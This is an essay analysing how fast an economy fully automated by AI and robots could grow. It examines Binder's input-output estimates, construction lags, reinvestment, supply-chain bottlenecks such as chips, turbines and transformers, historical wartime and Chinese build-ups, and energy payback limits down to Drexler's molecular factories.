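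Robots and computing make surprisingly little difference to how fast machines could reproduce themselves. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000, about the price of a small car, and replaces about four full-time workers because it hardly ever stops. If those workers earn $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. It could replace about 130 workers, at a computing cost of about $3,300 each, if $10^{15}$ operations per second are enough to match a human brain.

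In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing cuts the growth rate at current plant use from 0.56 to 0.33, a drop of two fifths, though he later wrote that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. The computing estimate could also be off by more than a factor of ten. Its source, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, the computing to replace one worker would cost about $330,000, nearly five years of the $70,000 wage that Binder uses. Early AI workers might be that inefficient, in which case growth would be slow until better software or chips made them cheaper.

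Rapid growth also uses up the best ores. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and each time it halves, miners have to process twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times as large would need twice as much capital for each tonne of copper. But mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain behind investment, and iron, the metal a fast-growing economy needs most, is plentiful. Poorer metal ores therefore lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

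Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Binder's table allows for this by doubling the capital needed for all extraction, which lowers the rate in emergency running from 0.79 to 0.70. That seems too optimistic for an economy that has to switch to electricity. His separate calculation for such an economy gives a rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at the costs projected for 2030. Four hours of storage doesn't last through a night. Adding construction lags would lower these rates to roughly 0.4, or a doubling time of about 20 months.

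### The lag formula

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a new plant or machine and its first useful output. It hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, but an economy that doubles every year would double twice before a two-year project produced anything.

Take an economy with one kind of capital, where each unit would produce $a$ new units a year if building took no time. With a lag of $T$ years, the capital that enters service today comes from output of $T$ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gT}$. Growth therefore solves

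$$g = a \, e^{-gT}$$

With $a$ = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, $g$ is 0.59. Doubling $a$ to 1.6 raises it only to 0.98. Other lags give these rates:

| Lag | Growth if a = 0.8 | Growth if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

More productive machines thus raise growth less the longer the lag is. If $a$ is 1.6, cutting the lag from two years to six months nearly doubles the growth rate. A superintelligence aiming for rapid growth might work as hard on building machines faster as on designing better ones.

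Erdil and Besiroglu get a similar result with a different model of delays, in which investment responds gradually to saving. With an average delay of 15 months ($1/a$ years, with $a$ = 0.8), growth falls to 62 percent of the rate without delays in their model and to 57 percent in Binder's.

Binder's main estimate assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, but builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is only about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a one-year project. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so crews of robots working day and night could plausibly build faster than Binder assumes. Lags alone don't rule out explosive growth, because even if buildings had an average lag of two years, the rate in emergency running would still be 0.48 before the correction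 for mining.

### How much people would consume

Nobody would reinvest everything. Economists often describe the choice between consuming now and growing faster with the Ramsey rule:

$$g_{\text{actual}} = \frac{g_{\text{max}} - \rho}{\eta}$$

The discount rate $\rho$ measures how much less people value the future than the present, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting $\rho$ to 0.10 and $\eta$ to 1.5 closely reproduces Binder's last row. Growth falls to 0.32 a year in emergency running (a doubling time of 2.2 years) and to 0.57 with no stops (1.2 years). At these rates the economy reinvests 54 to 60 percent of its output after replacing what wears out.

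That is far more than people invest now. If an automated economy reinvested a fifth of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment, the maximum rates of 0.59 and 0.95 would fall to 0.12 and 0.19. To grow 30 percent from one year to the next, it would have to reinvest between 28 and 44 percent. Net investment in the United States is around a twentieth of output, and at that share even a fully automated economy would grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. The calculated growth rate therefore depends as much on saving as on any of the physical limits.

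Today's low investment isn't a reliable guide to future investment, though, because, as Binder points out, there is little reason to build extra factories without people to staff them. If machines reproduced themselves in about a year, anyone who invested $1,000 could soon have $2,000. Competition would also push investment up. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other consumed half, the first would produce more than twice as much after two years. A country that felt threatened might not want to fall that far behind, although governments could also tax or limit the build-up.

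### Older methods and less durable machines

Binder considers his main estimate conservative because it uses the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In an automated economy the opposite would be true. When he allows the methods to change without any new technology, he estimates a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

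Factories without people don't need offices, car parks, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. With short construction lags, leaving these out brings the rate to 0.88 a year.

Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while another does the same work but costs $80 and lasts 10 years. The yearly cost of each is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the share that wears out each year. At 5 percent interest, the durable machine costs about $8 a year and the cheaper one $12. At 70 percent interest, which is about what capital would earn in a very fast-growing economy, the durable machine costs $73 a year and the cheaper one $64. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billion-fold during the durable machine's life, so the machine's output in later decades would add very little to its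 value when new.

Old production methods help for a similar reason. A steelworks in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel. Since then, the maximum rate with free labour has fallen by more than half, because industry kept replacing people with machines. Binder found 97 products comparable across the decades and had a computer choose the best method for each from those used in five different years between 1947 and 2017. Together with the other changes, this gives rates of 1.7 to 1.8.

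These estimates are much shakier than the main one. The figures for how far engineers could cut the durability of each kind of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, with no measurements behind them. A 1947 steelworks might also fail today's standards for quality and pollution. And the high rates assume that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and builds as fast as anyone has ever built. Solving the lag formula for $a$ shows how much depends on this:

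$$a = g \, e^{gT}$$

With a lag of six months, $a$ must be 1.6 for growth of 1 a year and 5.4 for growth of 2 a year. In the second case, each unit of capital would have to produce more than five new units a year. The lower end of Binder's range is plausible if automation makes old methods attractive again, but the upper end requires lags of a few months at most.

### Estimates based on robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how quickly the number of robots could initially double if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies but hardware stayed as it is today. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that of its capital. Forethought then shortens the estimated doubling time to a year or less, because automated factories could run at night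 and better management could raise output two to four times.

The starting figure of two years is a little too long, because new factories could begin producing before the two years ended. With continuous reinvestment and no wear, capital would double in $0.69 \times 5.4/2.6$, or 1.4 years. But the adjustments for management, which are guesses, shorten the estimate by more than this correction does.

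Forethought's other approach is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done in each would earn $240,000, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots would take longer because it would also require new factories, and today's robot price covers only a small part of what a factory costs. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers behind each robot.

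Forethought's overall conclusion is less precise than these figures. One passage puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". Forethought also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at some point. These products could grow quickly by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do.

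The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing a factory's output with its capital, and both estimates use data from the same American statistical office. The comparison based on the price of a robot is more independent, but Forethought trusts it less.

### Hidden assumptions

All these calculations assume full automation, so we can't use them to predict whether or when it will happen. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through machines. This is good evidence that existing hardware can do skilled work under a capable controller, but these jobs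 justified slow or expensive equipment. Today's general-purpose robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than repairing a blast furnace.

Binder also thinks a few remaining human tasks would do little to limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. But if only a quarter of the displaced workers could learn the job, production could grow only about sixfold. The remaining tasks might well be difficult, such as fixing unusual faults, so sixfold seems more realistic to plan with.

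His tables describe the average factory in 2017, and a new factory may need more capital. The statistics he uses value a half-worn building or machine at well below its original price, although it may still produce as much as when it was new. An expanding economy has to buy new ones at full price. If new capacity needed 50% more capital than the tables suggest, the maximum rate before lags would be about a third lower. New equipment has longer to go before it needs replacing, which would offset part of the difference, and better management by AI might offset more.

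Broad categories are another weakness. The tables list purchases for 398 industries, but the capital statistics cover only about 70, so Binder gives each industry the average of its wider group, even though a plant that makes advanced chips needs far more capital than most electronics factories. Data centres are only about 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, so even a large error in their cost might change the average very little. But a shortage of a hard-to-replace input can stop production even if little is spent on it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a table in dollars doesn't show how quickly anyone could build more.

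The calculation also leaves out land. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that far more sunlight reaches the Earth than people could use for a long time. They conclude that output could grow about 100-fold before either limit became serious, even without more efficient use of land or energy. At 30 percent a year, that would take 18 years. Difficulty getting permission to build is likely to limit growth long before a shortage of land does.

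A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. Binder would accept part of this, since he says his results describe what would happen if AI could do all human work. He claims that no known physical limit would then keep growth near today's rate, and the corrected figures support this well as long as people invest heavily.

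Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the probability of an unknown bottleneck. Economic growth has become roughly 30 times as fast since farming began, and one new bottleneck, limited population growth, has appeared in that time. Based on this, a statistical rule for rare events gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this to between 10 and 33 percent, partly because the economy could still grow quickly for some time just by replacing human workers with AI. Their adjustment is reasonable, but a single case provides little information, so the true probability could easily be higher or lower.

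## Supply chains and the change-over from today's economy

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if most of its industry makes goods used to expand industry. Machinery and basic metals together make up less than 2 percent of American output today, which is far too little. Automating restaurants and hospitals would not enable them to make lathes. Even if the whole economy were automated tomorrow, the United States would have to use its few existing steelworks and machine-tool makers to build more.

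### Starting from a small automated sector

Binder begins with a simple model of this change-over. Suppose investors divert a share $f$ of the country's yearly output, $Y$, to a new, fully automated sector, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. The new sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, $K$, grows at the self-reproduction rate $g$. It also receives $fY$ a year from outside:

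$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + fY$$

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after $t$ years is

$$K = \frac{fY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. For that it needs capital of $vY$, where $v$ is the capital required per unit of yearly output. Setting $K$ equal to $vY$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{f}\right)$$

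About 13 percent of American output goes into equipment, housing and other buildings, and Binder takes this as a rough upper limit on $f$. With $v$ at 3, the first doubling takes this many years:

| Share of output diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 percent | 15 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 percent | 23 | 12.5 | 8.8 |

Binder's own rounded results are about five years if 13 percent is diverted and about twelve if 0.1 percent is. Diverting a tenth as much adds only about $2.3/g$ years, because the new sector soon supplies most of its own capital. With $g$ at 0.6 and 13 percent diverted, outsiders have contributed only about a fifth of the sector's capital by the time output has doubled. The next doubling takes less than two years.

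The model is too optimistic because it treats every dollar of output as equally useful. A firm that builds houses could switch to building factories fairly easily, but money can't turn houses built this year into turbines next year. Binder had to track industries separately to find out how much this matters.

### Why electricity takes longest

His larger model covers 71 American industries. At each moment, a computer chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. If $x$ lists the industries' outputs, $z$ their capacities and $c$ what households consume, the plan has to satisfy

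$$Ax + Dz + B\frac{dz}{dt} + c \le x, \qquad x \le z$$

As in the calculation of the maximum rate, $A$ stands for materials, $D$ for replacing worn-out capital and $B$ for the capital that new capacity requires. Current production must cover all of these and household consumption. No industry can produce more than its capacity allows, and people keep consuming at least as much as they do today.

For almost any distant goal, the fastest plan is to build up the quickest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired goods near the end, so the planner's final goal hardly affects the early years. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip can save time by making a detour to use a motorway.

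In the model, machinery and metals double within months, since they start so small compared with what the build-up demands. Construction is somewhat slower. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the industries that growth depends on. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less slack to redirect, and they need a great deal of equipment. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's power supply ties up about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Because everything else needs energy, Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. These are the years until their output reaches each multiple of today's, assuming that new capacity is ready at once:

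| Utilities output | Current plant use | Emergency running |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Realistic delays lengthen this considerably. The next table assumes emergency running and adds a construction lag and a limit on how much of its output the country invests:

| Share of output invested | Average lag | First doubling | Second doubling |
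|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 more years |
| 50 percent | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |
| 50 percent | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 more years |
| 30 percent | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 more years |
| 30 percent | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Investing more than about 70 percent wouldn't speed it up, because the industries that make machines and buildings couldn't expand any faster. Dismantling existing assets for parts would save a few months at most, even if an unrealistically high share of the parts were reusable. Americans own about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but they are using most of them, and a house contains little that a steelworks needs.

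The model assumes that AI and robots can already do every job and that a planner knows exactly what to build. In a real build-up, investors would hesitate at first and builders would still be learning to use robots. But by the time full automation is possible, the economy may already have shifted towards making chips, robots and power stations. In August 2026 Binder summarised the result as electricity output doubling in about four years and again in another two. This is better read as what a country could do if it tried hard than as a forecast.

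### How many robots by 2030

With emergency running, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. He checks this against a 2025 Epoch AI study based on the supply of components, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Output of more established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months.

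The 2030 figure requires faster growth than that. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. To reach 5 million a year by 2030, shipments would have to double every seven months, and to reach 15 million, every six. A new product can grow at that pace for a while because it draws on existing industries. Fifteen million robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh less than 1 percent as much as the cars the world makes in a year. Specialised components, such as precision gears and strong magnets, would be harder to supply because few factories make them today. So the estimate is possible but close to the most anyone could expect, and it depends on the robots being good enough for millions of buyers to want them.

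### People working under AI direction

Before robots are plentiful, people could do physical work with an AI telling them what to do next. Forethought expects this to be the first stage of an industrial build-up, because AI will probably master office work before robots master manual work. It argues that this arrangement could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Forethought multiplies three rough guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, better management triples what organisations get done, and the number of manual workers doubles as people lose their desk jobs. This gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. It bases the first guess on evidence that in mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. For the second, it cites studies in which firms two standard deviations above the average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.

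These studies show how much workers and firms differ, but they don't show that instructions from an AI would close the gap. Some of the best workers are stronger or have practised for decades. Some of the best firms have better machines or locations, and others are productive because they employ better workers, in which case Forethought counts the same advantage twice. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a much smaller gain from better management. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only a third of the spread between plants to management, research, computing and education, which AI could supply. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by roughly an eighth.

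More workers also need more capital to work with. In the production function from the start, doubling labour without adding capital raises output by about 60 percent, and by less if labour and capital are strong complements. If physical output rose tenfold, electricity use would also have to rise roughly tenfold, unless factories became far more efficient. In Binder's model, an eightfold increase takes almost five years, even with robots and emergency running.

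A tenfold rise within a few years is therefore very unlikely, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note. But a much smaller gain would still help early in the change-over. Former office workers could staff night shifts in factories that now close in the evening, and inexperienced crews could install equipment that now has to wait for specialists.

### A robot city in the desert

In the podcast, Patel suggested that AI might not need to transform the existing economy. It could build a new city in the desert like Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing center, and fill it with robot factories that build more robot factories. If it needed experiments, it could add biology and chemistry laboratories. He imagined this robot economy growing by 10,000 percent a year while McDonald's and Home Depot carried on much as before.

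Erdil found this more plausible than an explosion based on software alone, but he doubted that one city would be enough. Its robots would need chips, and the semiconductor industry gets materials and equipment from all over the world. The city would have to reproduce that whole network or keep buying from it. He also expected AI to keep learning from wide use, as it had learned from about thirty years of text that people had put on the internet. A separate city would produce less such data.

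Erdil distinguished between the smallest set of industries that could reproduce itself and the set that would do so most efficiently. He thought the smallest could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as Shenzhen's. He later said that the United States would be large enough for explosive growth even if no other country adopted AI. But building a separate economy costs more than trading with the existing one, so he and Besiroglu expect AI to spread through existing markets.

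Growth of 10,000 percent a year means doubling every 55 days. Binder's most optimistic estimate for known production methods is a doubling time of about four months, so Patel's figure would require new technology. The rest of his scenario is easier to defend if the city can trade. In the simple model, an automated sector that received 0.1 percent of American output, or about $30 billion a year, would match the entire economy after 12.5 years with $g$ at 0.6. The formula allows the whole sector to be in one city.

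The disagreement is therefore mostly about imports. A city that bought its chips abroad could grow quickly until it needed more than the world's chip factories could supply. It would then have to build its own factories or slow down. Other countries could also impose an embargo, which Besiroglu agreed was plausible once they saw what AI could do.

### Are advanced chips the bottleneck?

A reader of Binder's calculation of the maximum rate objected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be harder than doubling anything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that starting more production can make up for long production times. The reader answered that this depends on whether spending more money can expand a very complicated industry very quickly, and thought the shortage might appear after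 the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder hadn't studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that the problem might be hidden inside one of his broader categories.

A rough calculation supports the reader's guess about timing. On Binder's figures, one AI chip does the work of about 16 people, so replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would take about 10 million chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world already had the equivalent of more than 15 million such chips at the end of 2025, though people were using them for other things. After four doublings, the same calculation gives 160 million chips. If AI workers need 100 times as much computing power, the top of the plausible range mentioned earlier, replacing today's workforce alone would take about a billion chips, and chips would be the bottleneck from the start. The timing therefore depends at least as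 much on how efficient AI software becomes as on chip factories.

A Samsung engineer who develops AI for chip production argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that chip factories would expand only a little faster with AGI. The article assumes an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. It estimates that capacity for advanced chips would then grow by 17 to 18 percent a year, instead of 14 percent, over the next two to three years. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over 4 years instead of 5.3.

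The argument that supply chains would slow the change-over rests on physical steps, such as those in chipmaking. A leading chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. A wafer, the silicon disc that becomes hundreds of chips, goes through thousands of steps over several months. A change at step 50 might cause an unpredictable defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the factory processes a thousand wafers a day. Manufacturers have historically needed one to two years of such trials to get enough working chips from a new process. AI can analyse each failure faster, but it still has to wait for the next batch.

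The engineer thinks humanoid robots wouldn't change much inside the factory, because machines already do nearly everything there except repairs. This is convincing for the factory, but less so for its suppliers, where people grind mirrors, assemble equipment and pour concrete. The engineer also admits that the 20 to 30 percent gain in the growth rate is a guess. A forecast for two to three years would be low in any case, because a factory started on the first day would barely have opened by the end.

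*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, also by an engineer, argues the opposite for complex equipment in general. Machines such as MRI scanners are expensive largely because skilled people put a lot of work into few units. If AI supplied that skill for almost nothing, such equipment should become much cheaper. The article's cost breakdown for a scanner comes from an AI model, and its author doesn't trust the exact figures. The argument is probably right about price, but cheap engineering doesn't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory.

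Long waits limit chip production less over ten years than over three. A three-year construction time delays the extra chips without limiting how many factories companies can start at once. That number is limited by the suppliers of specialised equipment, who would have to expand too. Manufacturers could also use older kinds of chip for some jobs, such as controlling a robot's motors, because making these chips doesn't require the most advanced machines.

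### Shortages in 2026

The boom in AI data centres is a small-scale version of the change-over, since investors are already diverting production to one fast-growing industry. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026. The 2026 figure equals about 2.5 percent of American output, though some of the money goes abroad.

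The market for memory chips shows how AI demand affects other buyers. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and fixed AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026. It expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent that year and to fall further in 2027. Shipments of phones priced under $200 would fall most, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Binder predicts the same effect on a larger scale. Physical goods would at first become more expensive, and more people might work in factories, because the build-up would compete with consumers for machinery and materials.

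AI companies were able to expand quickly in recent years partly because they started with a small share of chip production. In April 2025 Patel put AI's share of the most advanced capacity at about 5 percent. An industry with a share that small can double it without anyone building a factory, which is no longer possible once its share exceeds half.

News of long delivery times for other equipment can mislead, because they combine two different things. The wait for a new order is roughly

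$$\text{wait} = \frac{\text{orders already placed}}{\text{yearly output}} + \text{time to build one unit}$$

Buyers of large gas turbines face a long queue. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts and planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year during 2026, which makes the queue about four years long. Doubling output would cut it to two years, even if each turbine took just as long to make. GE Vernova planned to reach only 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, while its competitor Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to double its capacity in two years. Turbine makers remember the early 2000s, when an American boom in gas power collapsed and left them with factories they didn't need.

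Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel over long lines, also have long queues. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a manufacturing time of about three months, so roughly nine tenths of the wait was time in the queue before production began.

The machines that print the most advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet light, take much longer to make. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* calls this technique one of the biggest barriers to expanding production. Assembling a machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. ASML, the only manufacturer, sold 26 in 2019 and 48 in 2025, an increase of about 11 percent a year. Newer models also process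 more wafers per hour, so printing capacity grew faster than the number of machines.

Binder leaves queues out of his growth rates, which is right for an economy that has been growing fast for years and has built enough factories. But at the start of the change-over, manufacturers would already have a backlog of orders. They expand slowly now because they fear another collapse in demand and can't easily find skilled workers. Full automation would solve the labor shortage, but owners would still have to believe that the demand would last.

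### The fastest build-ups so far

The table below compares Binder's results with some of the fastest expansions on record. The figures for South Korea and China come from *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. The rows for Binder's model assume that the country invests half its output and that the average lag is six months.

| Case | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
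| American military aircraft production, 1940–44 | 100 percent | 1 year |
| American output as a whole, 1940–44 | 15 percent | 4.9 years |
| China's electricity production, 2004–07 | 14 percent | 5.2 years |
| South Korea's capital stock at its fastest | 13 percent | 5.6 years |
| Binder's model, first doubling of utilities | 17 percent | 4.3 years |
| Binder's model, second doubling | 35 percent | 2.3 years |

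The American war economy expanded in much the same pattern as Binder's model. Machine-tool production roughly tripled between 1940 and 1942. Between 1940 and 1944, annual production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 to 96,000, while electricity generation rose by somewhat more than half and steel production by only about a third. Factories could therefore multiply their output of particular machines many times over while the basic industries that supplied them grew much more slowly.

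The war may exaggerate what a peacetime economy could do. The United States had about eight million unemployed people and many idle factories in 1940, so part of the growth came from putting them to use. The government also stopped civilian car production in early 1942. But at the peak about 40 percent of output went to the war, and most of that became weapons, which can't produce anything. An automated economy that put the same share into steelworks and power stations would get further production from it.

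China and South Korea grew quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. Binder's model needs no new methods either, so their growth is a better comparison for it than for a forecast based on inventions. Patel asked whether China's growth of 10 percent a year was the same kind of growth as the explosion Erdil and Besiroglu expect. Erdil answered that China accumulated capital and adopted technology without a large increase in its workforce, whereas with AI the workforce would grow too. China's record therefore isn't an upper limit for an automated economy, but it shows how fast a large country with plenty of workers has built power stations.

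Tesla's Shanghai factory, which Binder uses as a benchmark for fast construction, is a better guide to how fast one factory can be built than to how fast a whole economy can change. Construction took 168 days, but the first deliveries came almost a year after work began in January 2019. Tesla also relied on existing suppliers, and at first only about 30 percent of the parts came from China. If all industries tried to build that fast in the same year, they would compete for the same cranes, steel and transformers.

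Binder's first doubling is only slightly faster than what China achieved in electricity and the United States in total output, so it is believable for a country with full automation and wartime levels of investment. No large economy has come close to the pace of the second doubling, which would depend on robots ending the shortage of workers that eventually slowed every expansion in the table.

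## Whether new technology could shorten the build-up

In Binder's model, as in the American war economy and China's power station construction, growth comes from making more of the equipment people already know how to build. A superintelligence might invent better equipment. If it designed a power supply that took a hundredth of the energy to build, or machines that copied themselves in weeks, past construction times would be a poor guide. Forethought notes that robots could multiply faster than it estimates if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology. Binder has since tried to calculate how much new technology could help. He starts with energy because electricity was the slowest part of the change-over in his model.

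### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. This limits growth because new panels need energy from old ones. Let $P$ be the power supply and $T$ the payback time. Even if all the power goes into building more supply,

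$$\frac{dP}{dt} \le \frac{P}{T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \le \frac{1}{T}$$

With a payback time of ten days, the supply can grow by at most 10 percent a day, which means doubling every 6.9 days, even if labour and land are free.

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. For an all-electric economy powered by such installations, Binder's input-output tables give a figure of 1.6 years. Other industries need much less of their own product to expand. Machine-tool makers could replace the machine tools their production depends on in 29 days, and steelworks could replace the steel theirs depends on in 19 days.

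### A solar panel that lasts a year

Most of a solar panel's weight is material that protects it outdoors for decades. Extra durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy, so Binder, with help from Claude, designed a system to last one year. Its panel is a plastic film like the sheets farmers lay over soil. The film unrolls on the ground, and steel staples hold it down. The panel has two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

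A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts at a sunny site, averaged over day and night. The film therefore repays its energy in 4,100,000/40 seconds, or a little over a day. Most of the energy goes into delivering the power where and when people need it. For a system that sends electricity 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night, the costs are:

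| Part of the system | Megajoules per watt delivered | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Better solar cells would hardly shorten the payback time, since most of the energy goes into making metal. Thermodynamics also sets a minimum for the energy it takes to turn ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that much. Even if every process in this design reached its minimum, the payback time would fall only by about a factor of three, to 3.4 days.

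### Adding delays and factories

Construction lags also slow this system. For example, refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning. Binder estimates that the average delay is 2.4 days.

The factories cost energy too. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62, so it needs 16 days to process as much energy as it cost. In a slowly growing economy this would hardly matter. In one that doubles within weeks, most factories are new and have made little so far, so each panel has to carry more of their cost. The payback time, in days, becomes

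$$T = 10.4 + 154\,g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate per day. Since $g$ can't exceed $1/T$, the fastest possible growth solves $154g^2 + 10.4g = 1$. That gives 5.4 percent a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in the supply chain and in building the factories raise it to 16 days. Binder also tried shorter power lines, systems without storage, and up to 12 days of transport and waiting at each link in the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

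Claude supplied the construction times, which are two to three weeks for most factories. They look like the weakest input, but the result is less sensitive to them than one might expect. If every factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's in Shanghai did, the same method would give a doubling time of about a month.

### What the energy estimate leaves out

These figures are only an upper limit on economic growth. Binder doesn't expect mining or smelting to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips need longer supply chains, and he found them harder to assess from first principles. According to his tables, with today's production methods and no construction lags, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. It would help a solar-powered economy more, because today's panels limit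 its growth rate to 0.48 a year. Better energy technology could therefore make up for the growth lost by giving up fossil fuels, but it wouldn't make the whole economy double every month.

Manufacturers also don't yet make all the parts at scale. Solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody mass-produces them. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires a year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55 to 50 percent. A few doublings of the world's energy supply would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater also contains iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

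### Factories that build with molecules

Eric Drexler has proposed a much more radical technology. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined molecular assemblers, tiny devices that build things by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out the physics of a factory that would fit on a desk. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler asked people to distinguish between the two books' proposals. The factory in *Nanosystems* has no free-roaming devices. Small machines join molecules into parts, and conveyors carry the parts to larger machines. The finished products can include more such factories.

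Small machines should be fast because their parts travel shorter distances. If a machine is $N$ times smaller in every direction and its parts move at the same speed, it completes $N$ times as many cycles per second. $N^3$ of these machines weigh as much as the original and together process $N$ times as much material. Drexler used a factor of a million. At that factor, a factory that now needs a year to process its own weight would need half a minute, but energy supply or heat removal would limit it long before it reached that speed. Binder points out that such factories would still need batteries and power lines if they stored energy or sent it across a country, which would keep their doubling times at weeks. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

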